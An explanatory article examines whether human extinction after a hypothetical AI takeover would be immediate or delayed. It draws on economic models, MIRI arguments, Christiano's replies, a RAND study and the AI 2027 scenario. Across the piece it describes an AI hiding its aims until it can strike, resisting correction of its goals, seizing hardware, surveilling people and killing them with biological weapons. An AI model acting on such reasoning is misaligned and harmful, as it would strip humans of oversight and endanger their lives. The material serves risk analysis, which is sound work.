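# Human extinction after an AI takeover: immediate or delayed

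## What takeover, immediate extinction and delayed extinction mean

An AI takeover is a hypothetical event in which AI systems gain effectively all decision-making power in the world, so that humans can no longer overrule them. Takeover and human extinction could each happen without the other, or they could happen years apart. Extinction is immediate if humans die out during the takeover or as its final step, within days to a few years. It is delayed if they live under AI rule for decades or centuries before dying out. If humans survive but never regain control of their future, the outcome is called permanent disempowerment.

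The closest thing to a formal treatment of the timing is *The Economics of p(doom)*, by the economists Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner (2026). *The Economics of p(doom)* describes several routes from takeover to extinction and models them mathematically. ("P(doom)" is slang for a person's estimate of the chance that AI ends in catastrophe.) It began as a working paper in March 2025 and was published in *Economic Modelling* in 2026. Most of the remaining debate takes place in posts by AI safety researchers, who often use the same words for different things.

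### Takeover and misalignment

Growiec and Prettner say a takeover has happened once transformative AI (TAI) makes the most important decisions and humans have no way to interfere. TAI is AI that can do every economically valuable task better than humans. It might pursue its own goals and come into conflict with humans over energy and raw materials, or people might voluntarily hand over their decisions because AI is cheaper and faster and because competitors who delegate more would beat them. The two economists expect the takeover to be irreversible either way, since AI capabilities grow so much faster than human ones.

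A takeover in this sense means only that an AI rules, and whether anyone dies depends on what the AI then does. The best outcome in the scheme, which Growiec and Prettner call "cornucopia", includes a takeover. In it, an AI that shares human goals runs a fully automated economy, slow human decisions no longer hold back growth, and humanity survives and benefits. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) similarly separates takeover from extinction. It describes the danger as humans losing control of their future, and adds that this "could endanger our very survival".

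"Loss of control" is a broader term than takeover. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) argues that humans can lose control without any AI gaining it, if AI systems cause enough disruption. For example, if that disruption made every government on Earth collapse, humans would no longer control events, but no AI would either. If humans then went extinct, their extinction would not have followed a takeover.

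An AI is misaligned if its goals conflict with human survival or flourishing. *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (2026) similarly defines a misaligned system as one that "optimizes for undesirable effects in the real world". Companies also use "alignment" to mean training a chatbot to give fewer unwanted answers, a sense that Growiec and Prettner explicitly set aside. An AI can be misaligned without hating people or being conscious. For example, an AI whose goal is to use all available energy for some project of its own is misaligned with people who need some of that energy to stay alive.

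### Extinction and permanent disempowerment

Extinction means the death of every human. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) uses this strict biological sense, so a catastrophe that killed billions would not count if anyone survived. Anyone who predicts extinction therefore has to explain how everyone would die. People live far apart and depend on infrastructure to very different degrees, and some could adapt after the institutions around them collapsed. An AI that devastated those institutions would still need another way to kill the survivors.

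The strict definition also dates extinction to the last person's death, even if extinction became inevitable much earlier. Sienicki and Sienicki distinguish losing the ability to reproduce from extinction. Suppose a takeover left ten thousand scattered people alive but unable to have children. Barring a technological rescue, the AI would have made extinction inevitable in the first year. But the last of those people might die ninety years later, so the extinction would count as delayed.

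Sienicki and Sienicki define permanent disempowerment as humanity losing meaningful influence over the course of civilisation and any realistic way of getting it back. People might still be numerous and prosperous. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* argues that a future of this kind, with no extinction and a good quality of life on fairly meagre resources, is a likely result of the current path of AI development. Permanence is hard to establish, because a century of failing to regain control wouldn't by itself prove that humans never will. Humans can also lose power to other humans. Bales, in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, gives the example of a group that uses AI systems to seize power for itself, which would disempower almost everyone without being an AI takeover.

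Writers often put several of these outcomes under one label. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) uses "takeover catastrophe" for a loss of control over humanity's future, the disenfranchisement of all humans, and extinction. *Levels of Doom* distinguishes disempowerment from extinction and notes that Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the best-known pessimists about AI, frames the case for ruin around extinction. Growiec and Prettner's p(doom) covers extinction or permanent disempowerment, so reading it as the probability of extinction alone overstates that risk.

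### How extinction can follow a takeover

Growiec and Prettner distinguish three cases. In the first, a sufficiently powerful misaligned AI causes extinction at the takeover. In the second, humans live on under AI rule while a risk builds up unnoticed, until a random event such as a nuclear war or the release of a bioweapon turns it into a catastrophe. In the third, the AI itself causes extinction later, after it has learned something new or gained a capability it lacked at the takeover.

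Their example of a new capability involves an AI whose goal covers only part of what humans consume and might leave out oxygen or some nutrient. As long as the AI can't provide the rest without the missing item, humans get both. Once someone (most likely the AI) invents a technology that separates them, the AI stops providing the item it doesn't value, and people die. Chance plays little role here except in when the technology is invented. With an unnoticed background risk, by contrast, the AI need not act against humans at all, and the year of extinction depends on chance.

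An AI that starts out aligned can also end up lethal. Humans keep learning about what is good for them, so a goal that looked right at the takeover may turn out to be wrong, and an AI that improves itself may come to interpret its goals differently. The outcome depends on whether the AI is corrigible, meaning able and willing to have its goals corrected when they prove wrong. Growiec and Prettner think that by default an AI would instead lock in its values and resist any later change, because changing its goals would make it harder to achieve the ones it already has. They add the possibility of delay to the earlier work of the economist Chad Jones, who treated the development of TAI as a one-off risk.

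### Hazard rates and survival curves

A common scale makes these cases comparable. The hazard rate, m(t), is the chance per year that humanity dies out at time t, given that it has survived so far. The clock starts at the takeover. A hazard rate of 0.01 means a chance of about 1% over the coming year. The survival probability, M(t), is the chance that humanity is still alive t years after the takeover. It starts at 1 and falls as the hazard adds up over the years:

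M(t) = exp(−∫₀ᵗ m(s) ds)

The expected lifespan, ET, is the average number of years humanity survives after the takeover. It equals the area under the curve of M(t).

With immediate extinction, the curve drops to zero at year 0, so ET is 0. If the AI kills everyone at a known later date T, the curve stays at 1 until T and then drops to zero, so ET equals T. A background risk produces a slow decline. If the hazard rate m is constant, the decline is exponential and ET is 1/m, so a hazard of 1% a year gives an expected lifespan of 100 years. The table shows M(t) for an example of each.

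| Course of events | M(10) | M(50) | M(150) | M(300) | ET |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction at the takeover | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 years |
| Extinction in year 100 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 100 years |
| Constant hazard of 1% a year | 0.90 | 0.61 | 0.22 | 0.05 | 100 years |

The certain extinction in year 100 and the constant hazard give humanity the same expected lifespan, but they spread the risk very differently over time. In the first case, humanity is safe until year 100 and then dies out. In the second, the chance that humanity has already died out passes one half around year 70, but there is a 5% chance that people are still alive after three centuries.

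ET is an average, so it is infinite if humanity has any chance of surviving forever. It can also be infinite when extinction is certain, if the survival curve falls slowly enough. Growiec and Prettner note that this happens when the curve declines like 1/t. They therefore calculate ET only where extinction is certain. Where it isn't, they use the long-run survival probability, the level at which the curve flattens out. That level is zero for any constant hazard, however small. Their claim that humanity survives indefinitely in the cornucopia scenario holds only because they leave out asteroids and every other risk unrelated to AI.

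### The decision tree

Growiec and Prettner arrange the possible futures as a tree with four forks, each with its own probability:

- p₁ is the chance that TAI arrives within some chosen period.
- p₂ is the chance that it takes over, if it arrives.
- p₃ is the chance that the AI is misaligned from the outset, if it takes over.
- p₄ is the chance that the AI is not corrigible, if it takes over and starts out aligned.

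Doom follows either from misalignment at the outset or from a good start without corrigibility, so

p(doom) = p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄

If p₁ = 0.8, p₂ = 0.5 and p₃ = p₄ = 0.3, values chosen only to show the arithmetic, the chance of a takeover is 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. Misalignment at the outset contributes 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12. The AI starts out aligned in the other 0.28 and fails later in three cases out of ten, which contributes 0.28 × 0.3 = 0.084. The total is 0.204. The remaining 0.796 consists of 0.2 for no TAI, 0.4 for TAI that never takes over, and 0.196 for a takeover by an AI that is both aligned and corrigible.

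Growiec and Prettner know of no expert estimates of the four probabilities. They made up nine sets of values that reproduce the p(doom) figures of well-known people and a group of forecasters, and they warn against attributing the individual probabilities to them. Here are three of their sets next to the worked example, with p(doom) split into its two parts.

| Set of values | p₁ | p₂ | p₃ | p₄ | Misaligned at the outset | Later failure | p(doom) |
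|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worked example | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.120 | 0.084 | 0.204 |
| "Radically Agnostic" | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.063 | 0.188 |
| "Machines of Loving Grace" | 1 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.090 | 0.105 | 0.195 |
| "Grok Will Know Better" | 1 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.080 | 0.072 | 0.152 |

Two people can agree on p(doom) and still disagree about when to expect doom. "Radically Agnostic" and "Machines of Loving Grace" give nearly equal values for p(doom), but later failure makes up a third of it in the first and more than half in the second.

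"Misaligned from the outset" describes the AI's goals on the first day, while "immediate" describes when humans die, so the 0.12 in the worked example can't simply be read as the chance of immediate extinction. An AI can have the wrong goals on the first day but kill humans later, perhaps because it still needs human workers or lacks some piece of technology. In Growiec and Prettner's example of an AI whose goal leaves out oxygen, they set humanity's expected lifespan equal to the time until the technology arrives. In their numerical exercises on how much risk a society should accept in exchange for faster growth, however, they assume that a misaligned AI causes extinction at once. Under that assumption, the worked example gives a survival curve with two steps. Given a takeover, M(t) drops from 1 to 0.7 at year 0, stays there until the AIs with locked-in values turn lethal (year 50 in one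 of their exercises), and then drops permanently to 0.49. Without that assumption, it is unknown how much of the drop happens at year 0.

The tree also has no branch for a misaligned AI that takes over and leaves humans alive, whether in control of their own affairs or without power. "Doom" already includes survival without power.

### How definitions change the answer

In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt defines takeover more narrowly, as misaligned AIs seizing effectively all power. He doesn't call it a takeover if the AIs acquire that power by paying humans or trading with them, and largely keep their agreements. This definition excludes the benevolent ruler of the cornucopia scenario and some of the voluntary handovers that Growiec and Prettner include.

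In the worked example, the chance of doom given a takeover is 0.204 / 0.4, or 51%. Given a takeover by an AI that is misaligned from the outset, it is 100%, because the tree includes no other outcome in that case. Greenblatt's guess for extinction given a takeover is around 25%, and most of the gap between that and 100% comes from the definitions. Greenblatt agrees that a misaligned takeover would leave humans disempowered, which Growiec and Prettner count as doom. The disagreement is about how often disempowered humans also die.

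Definitions of death vary too. Greenblatt counts a person as dead if an AI makes them radically different without their informed consent, or scans their brain and runs a digital copy when they would object on reflection. Uploads to which people consent don't count as deaths. Greenblatt also doesn't count it as extinction if humans make an informed choice to cease existing or to become something very inhuman, provided they could have carried on as they were. If an AI rewired every brain on Earth to approve of it, Greenblatt would call that extinction, but under the strict biological definition humanity would have survived. If every human chose to become software, nobody would have died by Greenblatt's count, but *Homo sapiens* would be extinct under the biological definition.

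Greenblatt also requires that the takeover cause the extinction. This is easy to judge if the AI kills people directly, but harder if an asteroid wipes out humanity 200 years after the takeover and humans would have deflected it had they still been in charge.

Greenblatt counts extinction as delayed only if it happens within 300 years of the takeover, and this deadline is the most important part of the definition. As Sienicki and Sienicki point out, avoiding extinction for a fixed period differs from avoiding it altogether. At a constant extinction risk of 1% a year, the deadline hardly matters, because the chance of extinction within 300 years is 95%. At a constant 0.1% a year, extinction is still certain in the long run, after 1,000 years on average, but the chance of it happening within 300 years is only 26%.

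## Killing humans during the takeover or just after it

The usual argument for immediate extinction is that killing everyone would be useful to an AI that doesn't care about people. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that Yudkowsky co-founded, makes this argument in *But why would the AI kill us?*. He asks whether a superintelligence, an AI that far surpasses humans in every field, including science and war, would leave people alone if it were completely indifferent to them.

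Soares thinks an AI that took over wouldn't let people live, partly because they depend on energy and matter that it could put to other uses. An indifferent AI would gain by consuming the biosphere as long as the process yielded more energy than it used. Earth holds only a tiny share of the solar system's resources, but the AI could take them and mine asteroids too. It could also kill people by surrounding the sun with energy collectors, which would freeze Earth. The resource argument is a reason to expect extinction at some point, though not necessarily early, because surrounding the sun might take decades. Soares's other argument is about security, which gives the AI a reason to hurry.

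### The threat of a rival superintelligence

The security argument assumes that people can resist the AI, that they can build a rival to it, and that killing them takes fewer resources than watching them forever.

Human resistance matters because an AI is less likely to achieve its goals if people switch it off or give it different ones. MIRI's *The Problem* (2025), an introduction to the case that AI is an extinction threat, describes both as obstacles that a capable AI with almost any goal would try to remove. But resistance alone is a poor reason for a superintelligence to kill everyone, because people can't overrule it after a takeover. Soares grants that humanity might stand no chance against it.

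People who have just built one superintelligence could build another, perhaps with different goals and comparable abilities. This second AI would be a more serious opponent than humans, so people would remain a danger to the first AI even if they were helpless in a direct fight. MIRI expects that an AI with an easy way to eliminate all its rivals would probably use it.

It doesn't follow that the AI would have to kill anyone. The weakest of the three premises is Soares's claim that killing people would be much easier than setting up surveillance that catches every attempt to build a rival, even as clever people try to evade it. Building a superintelligence probably takes many advanced chips, so an AI could seize the chip factories and data centres and leave the people alive. MIRI itself wants governments to stop superintelligence in much the same way, by tracking the hardware and confining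 advanced AI work to a limited number of monitored sites. Getting governments to agree to this would be hard, but an AI with effectively all power wouldn't need anyone's agreement. Watching people directly might also take few resources. One reply to Soares's post estimates that even several superintelligent guards per human would use little energy compared with what people need to stay alive.

The security argument for killing people rather than watching them supports immediate extinction much better than extinction a century later. Just after the takeover, the guards and sensors may not exist yet, and people still have chips, factories and the knowledge to use them. Once the AI controls the hardware and has built its surveillance, leaving people alive adds little risk.

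### An attack without warning

The most extreme account of how fast people could die is Yudkowsky's, who wrote in 2022 that losing a conflict with a powerful AI looks at least as deadly as a scenario in which everyone on Earth "suddenly falls over dead within the same second". One reason to expect such a sudden strike is that an attack that began in one region would warn everyone else, who might then shut the AI down. MIRI therefore expects a superintelligence to make itself either undetectable or indispensable until it can strike decisively.

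As a lower bound on what such an AI could do, MIRI imagines a small nation of brilliant scientists who think 10,000 times as fast as humans. They would do about 200 years of thinking every week. Physical experiments would slow them down, but MIRI still expects them to gain a lead in weapons like that of a 21st-century army over an 11th-century one.

However, a post by the research group AI Impacts, responding to Yudkowsky, argues that an AI that suddenly killed everyone in something like today's society would probably doom itself. Yudkowsky and Soares partly agree. According to The Spectator, they write in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that a new superintelligence would probably need humans at first. A sudden attack makes sense only once the AI can do without human workers, which might be well after it takes power.

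In *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, part of the book's online supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares predict that the AI will most likely wipe out humanity without needing to attack, as it "consumes the Earth for resources in pursuit of some end". MIRI thinks Earth could become uninhabitable within a few months if self-replicating machines multiplied exponentially and huge engineering projects gave off waste and heat. That is far slower than Yudkowsky's single second, but it would still count as immediate extinction.

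*Resources for Chapter 5*, another page of the supplement, argues that an AI wouldn't make an exception for people, because humans are almost never the most efficient solution to a problem and an AI is unlikely to care about them even slightly. Soares's post makes the same point with horses, whose numbers fell dramatically after the invention of the car. The ones that remain are there because some people like horses. Cows are still numerous because nobody can yet turn the same matter into something more useful than a cow. By that reasoning, even an indifferent AI might keep people past the first day, until it had something better to replace them with.

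### The indifferent AI as an equation

Growiec and Prettner formalise indifference as "failure mode 1", the first of five ways in which rule by an AI could go wrong. The AI chooses how much to produce each year so as to maximise

∫₀^∞ e^(−ρt) u(C†(t)) dt, subject to dK/dt = Y − C† − δK

C† is the quantity of some good that people don't need, such as paperclips, and u is the value the AI places on it. The discount rate ρ measures the AI's impatience. Y is total output, K is the stock of machines and computers, and δ is the fraction of that stock that wears out each year. The AI can turn its output into more of the good or into more machines. Human consumption is not in the problem, so anything people consumed would be a pure loss to the AI. The AI therefore gives people nothing and they die, so Growiec and Prettner set the survival probability M(t) to 0 from the moment of the takeover.

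The AI's indifference would make extinction instantaneous only if the AI could redirect every farm, power station and water supply at the moment of takeover without using up any resources, and if people died as soon as it stopped providing for them. But people have stores of food, and some could live for years on land that the AI hadn't yet put to use.

Suppose the AI takes T years to divert the last resources people need, and humanity dies out then. The same goal would lead to immediate extinction if T were two and delayed extinction if T were forty.

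T depends heavily on how fast the AI's industry grows. Suppose the AI uses 1% of the world's resources at the takeover and takes more only as its own economy expands. Growiec and Prettner suggest that an economy run by AI might grow by 20–30% a year. At about 26%, it would double every three years and use all the world's resources after about 20 years. If it doubled every month, it would reach that point in under seven months, which is close to MIRI's scenario. The AI could go faster by seizing what people already have, but then it might have to fight them, which the equation doesn't account for.

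The equation also leaves out human work. Growiec and Prettner start from a production function that includes it, then drop the term because machines eventually outnumber people so heavily that it hardly matters. This is reasonable in the long run, but less reasonable for the first months after a takeover, when the AI may still need human workers.

### Strong AIs, weak AIs and wars between AIs

In the comments on *But why would the AI kill us?*, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano agreed with Soares that a takeover could well kill billions of people, but thought Soares had given the wrong reasons. Christiano guessed that killing everyone would increase a powerful AI's resources by between a billionth and a trillionth. He also thought the AI wouldn't need to do it for security, because even a moderately advanced civilisation could devote much less than a trillionth of its resources to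 protection and face less than a one-in-a-billion chance of serious trouble from humans. Since killing people would make so little difference to the AI's resources or security, he argued, even a very slight preference for keeping them alive, or for killing them, would decide whether it killed them.

Soares answered that the post was only about an AI with no such preference. He thought that making an AI care even slightly about humans is almost as hard as solving the whole alignment problem. He also argued that an AI that did care slightly about "something kinda like humans" might replace people with an optimised imitation, which he counts as killing them. Soares and Christiano could therefore agree about what a fully indifferent AI would do and still disagree about whether anyone is likely to build one.

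A weak AI has much more to gain from killing people than a strong one. Christiano suggests that it might threaten people to make them back down and then carry out the threats. Killing people might also be its only reliable way to stop them from interfering. But a weak AI is more likely to fail. Another commenter thinks that the first AI to try to eradicate humanity may lack the means, in which case people would have a warning before a stronger one tried.

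Christiano considered conflict between AIs the most likely reason for humanity to die after a takeover. A month's delay to keep Earth habitable would matter little to an AI civilisation with billions of years ahead of it. But if two AIs are at war and each doubles its factories every month, an AI that holds back for a month will have half as many factories as its enemy and may lose. Both AIs might therefore kill people even if they would prefer to keep them alive.

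This cause of death matters only if two or more AIs stay evenly matched for a while. Soares doesn't expect that, because he thinks a single AI could gain a decisive advantage early and keep any fight over resources short. Growiec and Prettner also assume that one AI ends up in charge. They argue that an AI can copy itself onto all the available hardware, and that differences in intelligence between AIs would grow as each improved itself. They add that a lasting balance of power between several AIs would also be bad for human access to resources. The AIs also might not fight over people. A commenter on Soares's post expects competing AIs to cooperate in disempowering humans, much as the colonial powers did while constantly at war with each other.

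Christiano also thought an AI might kill people because it wanted to turn Earth in particular into a giant data centre, because it disliked humans, or because it was too impatient to delay its expansion into space. Such impatience corresponds to a high ρ in Growiec and Prettner's equation. He considered all of these explanations, along with war between AIs and the insecurity of weak AIs, more likely than an AI killing people incidentally for their resources because it didn't care about them at all.

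If Christiano is right about strong and weak AIs, an AI that is stronger at the takeover is better able to kill everyone but has less reason to. An AI that could barely take over might kill hundreds of millions of people to secure its position and be unable to reach the rest, while a vastly stronger one could take power without much of a fight. Deliberate extermination may be most likely in between, when the AI can already kill everyone but isn't yet safe from them. Competition between AIs makes that situation more likely, since an AI that waits until it is stronger risks losing to another one. Even a very strong AI could still kill everyone if it is truly indifferent to humans, because its industry could make Earth uninhabitable.

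### RAND's study of whether AI could do it

An AI might have good reasons to kill everyone but be unable to do it. *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, published in May 2025 by RAND, an American research organisation, examines whether an AI could cause human extinction in the strict sense, leaving aside whether it would try. Michael Vermeer, the RAND scientist who proposed the project, describes it in *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, an article for Scientific American. The team of a scientist, an engineer and a mathematician started from the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, because humans are too adaptable, numerous and widely dispersed. They then tried to disprove this by examining three threats: nuclear war, pathogens and changes to the climate.

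The hypothesis held up best for nuclear war. Vermeer's team concluded that even if an AI launched all of the world's more than 12,000 warheads, some people would probably survive the explosions, fallout and nuclear winter. They judged pathogens a plausible extinction threat, though the main obstacle would be communities that isolated themselves once they saw what was happening. Ordinary climate change wouldn't be enough, because people could move to places that remained habitable. Deliberately heating the planet could in principle leave no such places, but the AI would have to organise this on an industrial scale without being stopped. Overall, the team found extinction very hard to bring about, though not impossible.

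According to Vermeer, an AI would need four things, and its attempt would fail if it lacked any of them:

- the objective of causing extinction
- control over the physical systems that create the threat
- the ability to persuade people to help it and to hide what it is doing for long enough
- the ability to keep going without human support once society starts to collapse

Vermeer thinks someone could plausibly build such an AI, perhaps without meaning to. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* reported in September 2026 that the 2026 International AI Safety Report judged current systems incapable of causing humanity to lose control.

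Most of the obstacles in the RAND study, such as having to evade international monitoring and persuade people to help, apply while humans are still in control. After a takeover, the AI would control most of the physical systems and have much less need to hide. The study is therefore better evidence that killing everyone would be a difficult way to take over than that it would be difficult after a takeover.

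The first item on the list, an aim to cause extinction, isn't always necessary either. The AI in failure mode 1 never aims at extinction, but people die because it uses up the land, water and energy they need. Vermeer says that none of the team's scenarios could happen by accident, but those scenarios involve weapons, disease and deliberate changes to the climate.

### Killing nearly everyone

Vermeer points out that a pathogen that killed 99.99% of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive, and that the species could eventually recover from a few thousand survivors. To leave fewer than that, an AI would have to kill more than 99.9999% of the world's roughly eight billion people. The last survivors would also be the hardest to reach, since many would have already lived in remote places or hidden when the deaths began.

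An AI that already held power might not bother to hunt down the last few thousand scattered survivors. They couldn't threaten it, and without chip factories or a power grid they couldn't build a rival superintelligence for a very long time. The security argument therefore gives an AI a reason to kill billions of people, but hardly any reason to kill these few thousand. If Christiano is right that slight preferences decide the matter when the stakes are tiny, a slight preference for keeping them alive would save them.

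Still, nothing would protect the survivors if the AI wanted them dead. Responding to the RAND study, the Existential Risk Observatory objected that an AI in permanent control would have billions of years to carry out its plans. The survivors might also lose their land as the AI's industry spread, or die in a famine or epidemic that a larger population would have survived.

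## Why an AI might need humans alive for a time

An AI that killed everyone today would soon stop running, because people maintain the machines it runs on. The electricity would probably fail first, since people operate the power plants, repair the grid and make the spare parts. The chips would also wear out. AI Impacts puts their lifetime at about five to seven years and notes that replacing them takes one of the most complicated supply chains ever created. Each step depends on a few key companies scattered around the world. Their engineers learned much of what they know on the job, and it isn't written down, so other organisations have found it hard to copy.

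A superintelligence might work out the necessary skills by itself. AI Impacts replies that the AI couldn't be confident of that without trying, so an AI with long-term goals would be risking them on untested skills. Robots with hands as good as a human's wouldn't remove the risk, since most people have such hands and still find it hard to learn a trade. An AI without long-term goals might not mind dooming itself, but it would also have less reason to seize the world's resources.

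One commenter on the post agreed that an AI would need people for more than zero days, but thought AI Impacts had overlooked obvious partial solutions. For example, if everyone died, the AI could run a small fraction of the world's chips and keep the rest as spares, which might postpone its need for a chip factory by many years. But it would still need something to repair power lines within a month or so. How long an AI needs people therefore depends heavily on what robots can do and how many there are.

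### Self-sufficient AI

In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the AI evaluation organisation METR, proposed a term for AIs that no longer depend on humans. Cotra calls a population of AI systems self-sufficient if, after the sudden death of every human, "the AIs could keep making more copies of themselves indefinitely". The population includes the chips, the industry that makes and powers them, and the robots that run that industry. At first the AIs might multiply by making their code more efficient, so that more copies fit on the same hardware. Later they would have to mine quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch the wafers into chips and build new power plants. They would also have to cope with their own pollution and with rare events such as geomagnetic storms.

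Ability alone isn't enough for self-sufficiency under this definition. Suppose an AI could maintain the whole power grid by operating robots, but people still do the repairs and nobody has built the robots. If everyone died, the AI would have to build them before the grid failed. Cotra allows that it might find a creative way to do this, but she doesn't count such an AI as self-sufficient. She expects the gap between having the ability and using it to last no more than a couple of years, because AI companies and chipmakers will race to automate their own work.

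In a later post on her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, Cotra describes three thresholds that an industry could pass as machines take it over. At "adequacy", the machines can produce at least some output without humans. At "parity", losing the AIs would slow the industry more than losing the humans would. At "supremacy", output would rise if the humans left. Computer chess has already passed this last threshold, since a human partner adds nothing to the best programs.

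These thresholds, applied to the industry that makes chips and power, suggest that an AI might wait longer than it had to before killing everyone. Just past adequacy, it could survive without people, but killing them would still destroy most of its output. An AI in no hurry would do better to keep people working until they contributed very little, which might be years after it could first survive alone.

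### When AI could do without people

In 2026 the magazine *Asterisk* published *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a debate between Cotra and Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who writes the newsletter *Understanding AI*. Cotra thinks self-sufficient AI is more likely than not within ten years. Lee thinks there is less than a 10% chance of it within twenty years and a 10 or 20% chance that it never happens. His median estimate is fifty years.

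Cotra thinks the main thing robots lack is good enough AI. Factories already make thousands or tens of thousands of humanoid robots a year, and better AI could make them useful. Lee thinks robots' bodies aren't good enough either. A human hand is full of touch sensors and can pick up something fragile without crushing it, and a human body can work for decades and heal its own cuts. A prototype robot might cost a million dollars, run for an hour or two on its battery and need repairs after a few days.

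Lee has also seen simpler machines spread more slowly than he expected. He once wrote that delivery robots, little more than boxes on wheels, seemed about to be everywhere. Six years later the company that makes them was far bigger, but the robots still weren't everywhere. Even after someone builds a humanoid robot that matches a person, he expects it would take another 10 to 20 years to produce 100 million or a billion that are cheap and easy to repair.

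The time needed to build a large robot workforce depends heavily on how fast production grows and how long the robots last. Suppose factories make 10,000 humanoid robots this year and double their output every year. If the robots last, there will be ten million of them after about ten years. If output doubles only every three years, it will take about 24. If each robot instead breaks beyond repair after a week, keeping ten million working requires 520 million new ones a year. Even if output doubled every year, factories wouldn't reach that rate until about year 17.

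The two also disagree about unwritten knowledge. Lee thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared but left the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories. Cotra answers that companies will train AI on exactly these jobs, because chip production is a bottleneck and automating it would be profitable. She also expects AI to become good enough at learning that it could read the textbooks, do the work badly at first and improve by trial and error. But trial and error takes time, and an AI that began only after everyone had died would have to finish before the power failed, so it would be much safer to practise while people were still alive.

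Robots may not be the only way for an AI to become self-sufficient. Cotra can imagine superintelligent systems directing laboratory research to develop tiny, partly biological machines that copy themselves. Lee agrees that enough smart AI would probably find a way, but thinks it might take decades.

Both would change their minds if the next few years didn't go as they expect. Cotra wants to track the quality of robotic hands and the number of humanoid robots produced, and would move her dates later if general-purpose robotics stagnated. She would also like someone to measure how many people the AI industry needs to keep running, and whether that number falls. Lee would look at the number of humanoids, what they can do, and above all their cost and how easily they can be repaired.

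Cotra sees any automation of chip and power production as progress towards AI self-sufficiency. But Lee expects specialised robots to do 95% to 99% of many jobs while a person does the rest, so he would take a boom in such robots, with few humanoids, as a sign that people were still essential.

### Robots in late 2026

General-purpose robotics has kept improving so far. *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) introduced a Google DeepMind model that turns camera images and instructions into a robot's movements. According to the Chinese news site ifeng, DeepMind tested it on more than 200 real tasks and measured success rates 30% to 100% higher than an earlier baseline, depending on the type of task. In a trial on working Mercedes-Benz production lines in Hungary and Germany, a humanoid robot picked metal brackets out of bulk bins and sorted them for assembly with 96% success. DeepMind didn't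 disclose how many attempts this involved or how fast the robot worked.

The results vary a lot between tasks. The Chinese technology outlet Zhidongxi reports a 93% success rate for closing the lid of a toolbox but only 52% for sweeping rubbish into a dustpan. The earlier model had failed at both every time. Even a 96% success rate is low for work without human help. If a repair takes 20 steps and a robot gets each one right 96% of the time, it completes the repair without an error only 44% of the time. In a factory, a person can step in when the robot makes an error.

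General-purpose language models can control robots too. Artificial Analysis (2026), a firm that compares AI models, had them operate a simulated humanoid in ten household and industrial tasks. The firm had already tested models on physical robot arms in its lab. Anthropic found in its robotics tests that models mostly fail when they drive a robot's joints directly, but can complete real tasks when they supervise a controller that can already move the robot. Newer models were substantially better at adjusting their strategies and at turning images into suitable actions.

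These results fit Cotra's view that better AI makes existing robot bodies more useful. They don't answer Lee's questions about cost and durability, because simulated robots don't wear out and success rates don't measure how often real robots need repair. Politics may also limit the supply of robot bodies. The Next Web's *Google’s new AI can now walk a humanoid across the room* reported in July 2026 that many of them come from China and that the US had moved to ban future sales of Chinese-made robots.

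### The race ending of AI 2027

AI 2027, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and colleagues published in April 2025, has two endings. One of them, the "race" ending, is the best-known story of an AI that gains power first and kills people later. In it, a fictional American company called OpenBrain finds signs that its AI is misaligned but carries on because a Chinese competitor is only two months behind.

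In the AI 2027 scenario, OpenBrain's superintelligence, Agent-5, is advising the most powerful people in the US government by December 2027. AI 2027 calls this "probably the last month in which humans had any plausible chance" of controlling their own future. Agent-5 might be able to stage a coup, but people could still shut it down, so it gains influence through ordinary politics instead.

In 2028 the US and China set up special economic zones where AI plans all production. Workers who have lost their jobs elsewhere come for the high salaries and build factories, while Agent-5 instructs them in every detail through phones and augmented-reality glasses. By the end of the year the zones produce a million robots a month. In 2029 the American and Chinese AIs agree on a joint successor, Consensus-1. Governments think they have ended an arms race, but Consensus-1 serves the goals of its two predecessors.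 By then only a few niche industries still have anything to sell to the robot economy.

Consensus-1 keeps expanding, at first around the places where people live. In mid-2030 it decides people are too much of an obstacle, kills almost everyone with biological weapons and sends drones after the survivors.

In *AI 2027*, about two and a half years pass between the loss of control and the killing. Lifland explained in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview, that the AI is confident humans won't take back control and wants to be very sure it can run its own industry before it kills them. By waiting a few years, it would give up only a tiny share of the resources it could eventually reach in space. Lifland also said that the team hadn't thought much about the exact timing, so the scenario is more useful for the order of events than for the length of the wait. He puts the chance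 that a misaligned AI would kill everyone below 50%.

Extinction after two and a half years is soon enough to count as immediate. If Lee's median is right and robots can't replace people until the 2070s, the same scenario would leave humans under AI rule for nearly half a century. But Lee and Cotra were forecasting calendar dates, not how long an AI would take to become self-sufficient after a takeover. An AI that already ruled could put a large part of the world's industry into making robots, and might be able to replace people much sooner than companies would.

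*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), a follow-up to the scenario, estimates that AI progress has run at roughly 70% to 90% of the scenario's speed. At 75%, it would expect an "automated coder" in mid-2027, meaning an AI so good at programming that a leading company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using it. The AI Futures Project's earlier *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that Kokotajlo's median estimate for that milestone had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. If the whole scenario ran at 75% speed from its publication onwards, humans would lose control around the end of 2028 and die in the spring of 2032. Robot factories may not keep pace with software, though, which would lengthen the wait.

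### Whether people could use the delay

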